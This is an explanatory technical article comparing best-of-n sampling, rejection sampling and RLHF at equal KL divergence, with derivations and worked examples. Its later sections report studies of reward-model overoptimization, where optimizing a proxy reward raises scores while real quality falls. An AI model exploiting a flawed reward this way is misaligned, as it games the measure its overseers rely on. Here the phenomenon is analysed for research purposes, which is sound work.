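# Best-of-n sampling and rejection sampling compared with reinforcement learning for alignment at equal compute

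## Two ways to optimize a language model against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to get better answers from a language model using a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. RL uses these scores to change the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt with its weights unchanged, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. RL takes a lot of compute once, during training, and adds none per answer, while best-of-n needs no further training but takes about n times as much compute for each question.

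### From human comparisons to a reward model

Both methods start from a base policy, which is the model before RL or selection. Many papers call it the reference policy. "Policy" is the RL term for a model seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. Developers have usually trained the base policy on internet text and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which are example answers written by people.

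Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields many comparisons. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. For a pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, training minimizes

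−log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. Under this loss, a gap of 0 between two scores predicts that human judges will split evenly, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 2 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 2 from another.

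### One prompt through both methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model in a loop. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. The training program subtracts a penalty for drift from the base policy. An algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less so. PPO also limits the size of each adjustment. The updated model then answers the next batch.

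The penalized reward has a simple form, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model being trained and π₀ the base policy. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

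If four answers to a prompt, A to D, score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns A, the highest-scoring answer, and discards the rest. The scores are the first row of a worked example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

RL compares each score with an expected score, which PPO gets by training a separate network called the value function. Suppose the value function predicts 0.425, the average of the four scores. A is then 0.275 above the prediction and C is 0.075 above, while B is 0.125 below and D is 0.225 below. The update makes A and C more probable, A more strongly, and makes B and D less probable. The penalty is zero at the start because the model and the base policy are identical. After some updates, the model may write A three times as often as the base policy did. With β at 0.1, the penalty on A is then 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, which reduces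 its net reward from 0.7 to 0.59. This penalty grows as A becomes more probable, so the model gains less from moving further toward A. If D has become half as probable, the same formula adds about 0.07 to its reward.

After the RL run, a user draws one answer, which is more likely than before to resemble A, and the change can carry over to prompts that weren't in training. Best-of-4 leaves the model unchanged, so the next prompt requires four samples again. Real training repeats the RL update many times. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives a batch size of 512 and 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 sampled answers, with each iteration taking about 330 seconds for the largest model. Companies often use techniques related to best-of-n in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, according to Lambert.

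### Measuring the distance from the base policy

The penalty in RLHF is, on average, β times a quantity that recurs in every comparison between the two methods. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a new distribution P from an old one Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

with the sum running over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and the base policy gives each half the time. After training, the model gives yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. A model that always gave yes would stand at log 2, or 0.69 nats. Had the base policy given yes only once in a hundred tries, always giving yes would cost 4.6 nats, so making a rare answer standard is expensive. Swapping P and Q in the 90% case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, which is why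 mathematicians do not count KL as a true distance. RLHF normally uses the version with the new model first.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, though no weight has changed, because selection changes which answers come out. If the reward model prefers yes, best-of-2 returns no only when both draws are no. It returns yes three times in four, at a cost of 0.13 nats. (The general formula in common use, log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved.)

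A post by OpenAI gives a way to picture larger KL divergences. If someone samples from the base policy until an answer lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability under the base policy. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to sampling until an answer is among the best 1 in 22,000.

### Three procedures called rejection sampling

In the literature on these methods, one name refers to three different procedures, and readers who don't know this will misread many papers.

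In statistics, rejection sampling uses draws from an easy distribution, p, to sample exactly from a harder one, q. It requires a constant M such that q(y)/p(y) never exceeds M. Each draw from p is accepted with probability q(y)/(M p(y)), and the accepted draws follow q. In the yes-or-no example, M is 1.8, and the sampler turns the 50% base policy into the 90% one by keeping every yes and keeping each no with probability 1/9. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which warns of the confusion over the name, notes that the acceptance rate tends to be very low for high-dimensional data, so most draws are wasted.

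Many papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which has no acceptance probability and always returns exactly one answer. For example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system that browses the web to answer questions, lists the method as "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)".

"Rejection sampling" can also refer to a training method. *Llama 2* describes "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning", in which the model writes K answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on the picked answers as if people had written them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shortens the name to "rejection sampling" and sets K between 10 and 30. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, uses such a step between two rounds of RL. It draws four answers per question and ends with about a million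 filtered examples. This training changes the model's weights, and the finished model answers with a single sample.

Statistical rejection sampling turns into best-of-n as β, the weight of the KL penalty, goes to zero. The exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty is the base distribution with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled, known as the exponential tilt. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) samples from it by accepting each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. For the four answers above and β = 0.2, the acceptance probabilities are 1 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.37 for C and 0.08 for D. At β = 0.02, the probability for C drops below 1 in 20,000, and in practice only A is accepted.

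From here on, "best-of-n" means selection without training, "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" means training on selected answers, and "exact rejection sampling" means the statistical procedure.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on labelers whose rankings were not in its training data, it predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among humans. The rest is error by the reward model, and both RL and best-of-n will favor answers that it overrates.

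The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes, and the gold reward is the measure of real quality behind it. The gold reward is ordinarily the judgment of careful human judges, which is slow and expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The small models supplied the proxy reward and the large one the gold reward, so the researchers could measure the gap between the two at any point. Overoptimization occurs when raising the proxy reward further no longer raises the gold reward, or lowers it. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human labelers. Light optimization improved their summaries, but heavy optimization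 made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

### The missing baseline

The headline results of early RLHF compare one answer from a model trained with RLHF to one answer from a model trained without it. In Stiennon and colleagues' evaluation, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Their baselines also included the supervised model and versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, but not the supervised model with InstructGPT's reward model choosing among several of its answers.

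These results show that RLHF works, but not how much of the gain comes from updating the weights, because the reward model adds new information about what people want, and best-of-n selection can use that information without training the language model. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n in the same paper to compare reward models with an older automatic metric. In WebGPT a year later, people preferred best-of-64 answers to those from RL.

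One way to quantify the omission is to count how many samples from the base policy equal one sample from the RL-trained model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls this number the exchange rate and measures it for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on 398 prompts. With a perfect selector, one that finds a correct image whenever the batch contains one, the rate is 7.5. With an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the selector, best-of-16 is still 9.3 percentage points behind a single RL image when scored by automatic judges, and 5.5 or 6.5 points behind in two rounds of human checking. On the four fifths of prompts that do not specify where objects go, best-of-16 is about as good as RL. On the rest, a person looking through eight base images finds a correct one for 52% of prompts, while a single RL image is correct for 92%.

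On other tasks, best-of-n needs far more samples to match RL. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models that write programs to draw pictures, estimates that the base model would need between a million and 100 million samples. That estimate is extrapolated from fitted lines, but it would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for best-of-n to be a practical substitute.

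### Equal KL, equal reward, equal compute

A fair comparison of the two methods has to hold KL divergence, reward or compute equal. Which method performs better can depend on that choice.

Comparing the methods at equal KL shows which one gains more quality for the same departure from the base policy. Best-of-n looks much better by this measure, since Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL to reach the same reward. However, they concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to its KL without making its answers better or worse.

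Matching on proxy reward means comparing the methods' gold rewards at the same proxy score. Most of the difference between them then disappears. In the same experiments, RL started somewhat behind best-of-n on this measure but later peaked at a higher gold reward, so the ranking depends on how strongly one optimizes. The exchange rate is the same kind of comparison, with accuracy in place of reward.

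Which method uses less compute depends on how often people will use the model. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with RL before anyone could benefit from it. Best-of-n sampling avoids this training but generates n responses to every query, so it would use less compute for a few thousand summaries but soon use more for a product with millions of users. In one example, Bhatnagar calculates that an RL run of 1,000 GPU-hours uses less total compute than best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts.

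## What best-of-n does to the output distribution, and how near it is to optimal at equal KL

Best-of-n sampling in effect produces a different model, with its own probability for every answer. A short formula describes this distribution. We can use it to calculate best-of-n's win rate and KL divergence by simple integration, and to compare best-of-n with the best result that any form of RL could reach at the same KL.

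### How selection changes each answer's probability

Best-of-n responds only to the order of the scores, so the formula uses ranks. For a given prompt, let F(y) be the reward quantile of answer y, meaning the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than y. An answer with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy writes. If scores vary continuously and never tie, the quantile of a base-policy answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Running best-of-n is then like drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest. All n numbers fall below u with probability uⁿ, and the derivative of uⁿ is the density of the largest one, n·u^(n−1). The new probability of an answer is therefore

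πₙ(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π₀(y),

which is the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use. The factor in front of π₀ is the number of times more likely the answer has become. With n = 4, the best possible answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. Answers above roughly the 63rd percentile gain probability, and those below it lose some. No answer can ever become more than n times as likely as before.

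A real language model's answers are discrete, and Beirami and colleagues derived the exact formula for that case. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F⁻(y) is the probability of scoring strictly lower than y. In the earlier example, answers A to D score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the base policy gives each of them a quarter of the time, best-of-4 returns A unless all four draws miss it, which makes A the result 68% of the time. It returns C 25% of the time, B 6% and D 0.4%. The average reward rises from 0.425 to 0.624.

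### Win rate and KL divergence

An answer's quantile is also its chance of beating a random answer from the base policy, so the win rate of any policy is the average quantile of its answers. For best-of-n that average is

∫ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1), with u running from 0 to 1.

A counting argument gives the same result. If we draw n + 1 answers from the base policy, use n of them for best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1).

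The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor n·u^(n−1):

∫ n·u^(n−1) · [log n + (n−1) log u] du = log n − (n−1)/n.

The second term comes from the average of log u, which under this density is −1/n.

| n | Win rate against the base policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

The judge in these win rates is the reward model that makes the selection. Human raters who disagree with it will report lower figures.

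### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

For several years papers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues used a coin-flip example to show that it can be far too high. With the 50% base policy from the yes-or-no example and a reward model that prefers yes, best-of-n returns no with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of an answer that is no with probability p. At n = 4 the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the divergence has almost reached its ceiling of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula keeps growing without limit as n increases, although the output distribution barely changes. The win rate levels off at 0.75, because the base policy also says yes half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

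Mroueh's proof of the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows why the formula can overestimate the KL divergence but never underestimate it. An answer with probability one half covers half of the quantile scale. As n grows, the winning draw moves toward the top of that half, and the formula includes this movement in the divergence even though the user still reads the same "yes". Turning a quantile into an answer is a way of processing a random quantity, which can never increase a KL divergence. The formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Tied scores also break that condition. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of code rewarded by the share of test cases it passes, where many different programs earn the same score and the quantile is no longer evenly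 distributed.

The formula overstates the divergence more when the base policy is likely to repeat itself. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n−1)δ, according to Beirami and colleagues. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats, and a paragraph of text usually has a far lower probability than that δ. Short factual answers can be much more probable. When Google's Gemma 9B model answered "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

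For such cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on ε, the base policy's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned:

dₙ(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

When ε is tiny compared with 1/n, the first term dominates and the estimator matches the old formula. When n is large enough for the answer to appear in nearly every batch, the second term dominates and approaches log(1/ε), the divergence when the model always gives that answer. For the coin at n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, which is much closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, the estimator never understates the divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with it.

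Published plots of reward against KL that use the old formula overstate best-of-n's divergence, so its true curve is at least as good as the one shown.

### Measuring the KL of a trained policy

The divergence of a model trained with RL has no formula in n, so researchers estimate it from samples. They draw answers from the trained model, compute log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) for each by summing the differences over its tokens, and average the results. The estimate is right on average but noisy. For the earlier policy that raised yes from 50% to 90%, the true divergence is 0.37 nats. Each yes contributes log 1.8, or 0.59, and each no contributes log 0.2, or −1.61. About a third of ten-sample batches contain only yes answers, which gives an estimate of 0.59 nats.

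KL is hard to estimate because real answers are long and the space of possible answers is enormous. Gui and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty for RL in particular. The RL penalty uses the same log-ratio as the estimate, so the optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate. In their experiments, models with similar estimated KL also differed widely in the length of their answers. Best-of-n never optimizes against an estimate of its own KL. A comparison at equal KL therefore compares a known upper bound for best-of-n with a noisy estimate for RL, and small differences between the two methods deserve little trust.

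### The exact optimum of KL-penalized RL

The proof that the exponential tilt is the optimum of KL-penalized RL takes only a few lines. For one prompt, the average penalized reward is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The denominator does not sum to 1, so divide it by its total, Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), and call the result π*:

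π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is now β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the exponential tilt π* is the unique best policy. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give a similar derivation line by line. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimum is also an exponential tilt under a hard limit on KL instead of a penalty, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

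In the example with four answers, the exact divergence of best-of-4 is 0.59 nats. A tilt with β of about 0.15 has the same divergence and returns A 73% of the time, C 19%, B 5% and D 3%. Its average reward is 0.628, compared with 0.624 for best-of-4. Best-of-4 therefore achieves 98% of the largest gain in average reward possible at that KL.

The tilt is hard to sample from even when its formula is known, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. RL is one way to approximate it, and a softened best-of-n is another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. At a fixed λ, the output approaches the tilt as n grows, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the remaining divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With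 1,000 samples, this bound is 0.04 nats at λ = 0.2 but 5.5 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too weak to be useful, so it guarantees close agreement only for fairly gentle optimization.

### How close best-of-n comes on win rate

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL. Since win rate is the average quantile, the question is an RL problem with F(y) as the reward, and the previous derivation answers it. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y) e^(cF(y)) for some positive constant c. With continuous scores, quantiles have the same even distribution for every prompt and every reward model, so both quantities depend on c alone:

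win rate = [(c−1)e^c + 1] / [c(e^c − 1)]

KL = [(c−1)e^c + 1] / (e^c − 1) − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

At best-of-4's KL of 0.636 nats, solving for c gives about 4.92. The optimal policy then has a win rate of 0.804, compared with 0.800 for best-of-4. The optimal policy makes the top answer almost five times as likely, while best-of-4 makes it four times as likely. The optimal policy also keeps a small probability for the very worst answers, which best-of-4 almost never returns. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point, and falls to about a hundredth of a point at n = 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) narrows the gap further by drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution, which comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy when the reward is a quantile.

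Gui and colleagues prefer win rate to average reward because comparisons between answers show only which one people like better, so any rescaling of the rewards that keeps their order fits the comparisons equally well. They accept that win rate is the wrong measure where scores have an absolute meaning. It counts narrow and large wins equally, so a policy can be nearly optimal on win rate and still fail to produce the rare answers that are far better than the rest.

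Best-of-n's near-optimality at equal KL also does not carry over to equal compute. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed score. If a fraction w of base answers pass, this procedure needs 1/w draws on average, its KL is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. With ten draws on average, it wins 95% of the time at a KL of 2.30 nats, while best-of-10 wins 91% at 1.40 nats. When the threshold is lowered until the procedure's KL is also 1.40 nats, its win rate falls to 88%. Which procedure is better therefore depends on whether KL or compute is more tightly limited.

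### How close best-of-n comes on reward

For average reward, the answer depends on how rewards are distributed under the base policy. The simplest case is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by e^(r/β) gives another normal density with the same spread and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. The divergence between the two is the square of the shift divided by 2σ², so the gain from the tilt is

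gain = σ√(2·KL).

The gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws, which statistical tables supply.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the possible gain in these rows. The tilt could match best-of-16 with a KL of 1.56 nats instead of 1.84.

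Best-of-n is exactly optimal when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, up to a shift and a positive scale, because the best-of-n factor n·F^(n−1) equals e^(log n + (n−1) log F), an exponential tilt with log F as the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that with continuous, distinct rewards this is the only case where best-of-n is exactly optimal. These log-quantile rewards have a maximum, and larger shortfalls below it are exponentially rarer.

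Best-of-n falls furthest short of the optimum when a few rare answers are much better than all the others. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239, with a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilt with the same KL reaches 0.318 by making the best answer nearly seven times as likely while barely changing the probability of the middle one. Best-of-4 cannot multiply any probability by more than four, and because it depends only on how the rewards rank, it also makes the middle answer two and a half times as likely. It achieves about two thirds of the tilt's gain in average reward. According to the paper's plot, best-of-n approaches the optimum in this example only when n is around 50.

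Best-of-n has a second loss relative to the optimum when the comparison averages over many prompts. Its KL is the same, or nearly the same, on every prompt, while the tilt's KL is larger on prompts where rewards vary more. Suppose the standard deviation of reward, σ, is 1 for half of the prompts and 3 for the other half. Best-of-16 gains 3.5 on average. A tilt with one β for all prompts and the same average KL uses 0.37 nats on each prompt in the first group and 3.3 on each in the second, and gains 4.3 on average. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 82% of the optimal gain, compared with 92% on a single prompt.

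### What a large RL deficit means

In all these cases, best-of-n falls short of the tilt. By definition, no policy with the same KL has a higher average reward than the tilt, and KL-penalized RL would produce the tilt if training worked perfectly. So when an RL-trained model earns much less proxy reward than best-of-n at equal KL, the cause is the training procedure, not the objective. Training may have stopped too early, the gradients may have been noisy, or some of the KL may have come from changes that do not affect the reward. Better training could close such a gap without a new reward model or a different penalty.

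Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, turned this argument into a measurement that needs no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. Solving the tilt's formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Averaging this once over the tilt's answers and once over the base policy's, then subtracting, gives the exact gain:

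gain = β · [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)].

For normally distributed reward this reduces to σ√(2·KL), and for other distributions it gives a different curve. The same gain is also a covariance under the base policy, between the reward and the weight e^(r/β)/Z:

gain = Cov(r, e^(r/β)/Z).

The researchers could compute both r and e^(r/β) from the base policy's own answers, so they could estimate the highest reward possible at each KL before training anything. They used 10,000 answers per prompt, though about 1,000 were enough. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n was at or near this limit. Tuned runs of PPO fell far below it, as did tuned runs of GRPO, a related algorithm that replaces the value function with the average score of a group of answers.

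The result locates the fault in training for those two tasks, with models of one and seven billion parameters. It concerns proxy reward only.

### General bounds and long answers

The square-root law from the normal case is also a ceiling for many other distributions. Mroueh proves that if the reward under the base policy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than a normal distribution would allow, then every policy satisfies

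gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The bound applies to any algorithm, including RL and best-of-n. For best-of-n, substituting the KL formula gives σ√(2(log n − (n−1)/n)). Only a different distribution of rewards raises the bound. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL, so a base policy that occasionally produces an outstanding answer leaves more room for improvement than one whose answers are all similar.

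Other theorems compare the two output distributions directly. Yang and colleagues start by bounding how far a policy within the KL limit can be from the tilt. Its divergence from the tilt is at most the amount by which its reward falls short of the tilt's, divided by β. In the example with four answers, the shortfall of 0.004 puts best-of-4 only 0.026 nats from the tilt. Two methods that get nearly the same reward at the same KL must therefore produce nearly the same answers with nearly the same frequencies, at least when β is not very small.

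They then study answers of m tokens under two strong assumptions: the model draws each token independently, and the reward is a sum over tokens. If the KL limit is δ nats per token and n = e^(mδ), the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Real language models choose each token based on the previous ones, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which the next token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. Their proof still assumes that the reward is a sum of local terms, which does not hold for a judgment of a whole essay. Dividing by m also weakens the claim, since the total divergence could keep growing, only more slowly than m. Numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more reassuring for small problems. For any n up to 1,000, the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats with random distributions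 over more than 1,000 outcomes, and it stayed below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten outcomes.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M. The bound contains the factors 1/√n and e^(2M/β). Because β has to shrink as the KL limit rises, the exponential factor grows faster than 1/√n falls, so the bound is of little help for strong optimization.

### The exponential cost of distance

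For large n, the KL formula is close to log n − 1, so reaching a given KL takes about e^(KL+1) samples, and each additional nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. Reaching five nats takes about 400 samples, and reaching ten takes about 60,000. OpenAI gives the latter figure for matching the distance its RL runs typically covered on tasks such as summarization. Reaching thirty nats would take about 3×10¹³ samples, or eleven months for one question at a million answers per second. More samples do not always help, because the true divergence of best-of-n can never exceed the logarithm of one over the best answer's probability, as in the coin example.

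The theorems on long answers also require exponentially many samples, n = e^(mδ), so a modest shift of 0.1 nats per token, or 10 nats over 100 tokens, takes about 22,000 samples. The method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues has a similar limit, because an estimate of KL from N base samples cannot exceed log N, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples.

RL avoids this problem because it changes the probability of each token, whereas best-of-n can only select among complete answers. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens, each yes or no with equal probability, and the reward counts the yeses, then raising the share of yeses to 75% requires a KL divergence of 13 nats. Only about one answer in 3.5 million from the base policy has 75 or more yeses, so best-of-n would need millions of draws for every query. A model trained to produce yes with 75% probability at each token will typically produce about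 75 in its first answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses this setting and finds that tilting single tokens and tilting whole answers give the same trade-off between reward and KL, but that selecting among whole answers becomes inefficient as they get longer.

Repeated training also compounds the effect of best-of-n. Suppose a model could learn to reproduce its own best-of-4 distribution perfectly, as Gui and colleagues' training method, BoNBoN, aims to do. Best-of-4 from the new model would then equal best-of-16 from the original, and a third round would equal best-of-64. After 22 rounds and only 88 draws per prompt, the model would match best-of-n with n = 4²², or 1.8×10¹³, at a divergence of about 29.5 nats. Actual training never imitates perfectly, and its errors accumulate over rounds. RL still benefits from the same compounding, because each batch of answers comes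 from a model that earlier updates have improved. How much of this divergence is useful depends on the reward model. In OpenAI's experiments, the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats.

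## Best-of-n and RL at equal KL when the reward model is wrong

The comparisons so far treated the reward model's scores as correct. But reward models make errors, so a policy that moves away from the base policy gains gold reward at first and can later lose it. Best-of-n and RL reach that turning point at very different KL divergences. Gao and colleagues measured gold reward against KL divergence for both methods in 2022, and many later studies build on their results.

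### The rise and fall of gold reward

In most of their runs, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A large gold reward model stood in for human judges and always labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred, so the proxies learned from labels without noise. The researchers then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and PPO with no KL penalty. They set the base policy's average gold reward to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

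One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smallest proxies readily gave high scores to bad answers. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", and best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results follow smooth curves when averaged over many questions, but they are erratic for a single question. At n = 30,000, an answer about potholes had a gold score of 0.55.

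With d standing for √KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The term αd is a gain proportional to √KL, as in the square-root law for normally distributed rewards. The other term is the loss from overoptimization. For best-of-n this loss is β·KL, which eventually outgrows the gain, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, gold reward would peak at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400, and would be back at the base policy's level at 25 nats. In the RL formula, the loss per unit of d grows only with log d, so the decline is much slower. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must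 be wrong for very small KL, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results with both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For RL, a single α worked for every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

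The RL formula also gives a prediction about collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k because the formula fails at small distances.

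### Why equal KL is a poor match between the methods

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a much higher KL. The KL of best-of-n grows with log n because all its answers come from the base policy. In PPO, each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have moved, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n therefore does better at a small KL. At a larger KL, best-of-n may be past its peak while RL is still improving, so the ranking depends on the KL used for the comparison.

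KL also counts changes that don't affect quality. If the base policy opens each answer with one of two greetings, chosen equally often, a model that always uses the same one has moved 0.69 nats without getting better or worse. Eliminating a harmful answer that the base policy gave 1% of the time moves the model only 0.01 nats. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Their curves for the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although the RL curve still peaks higher.

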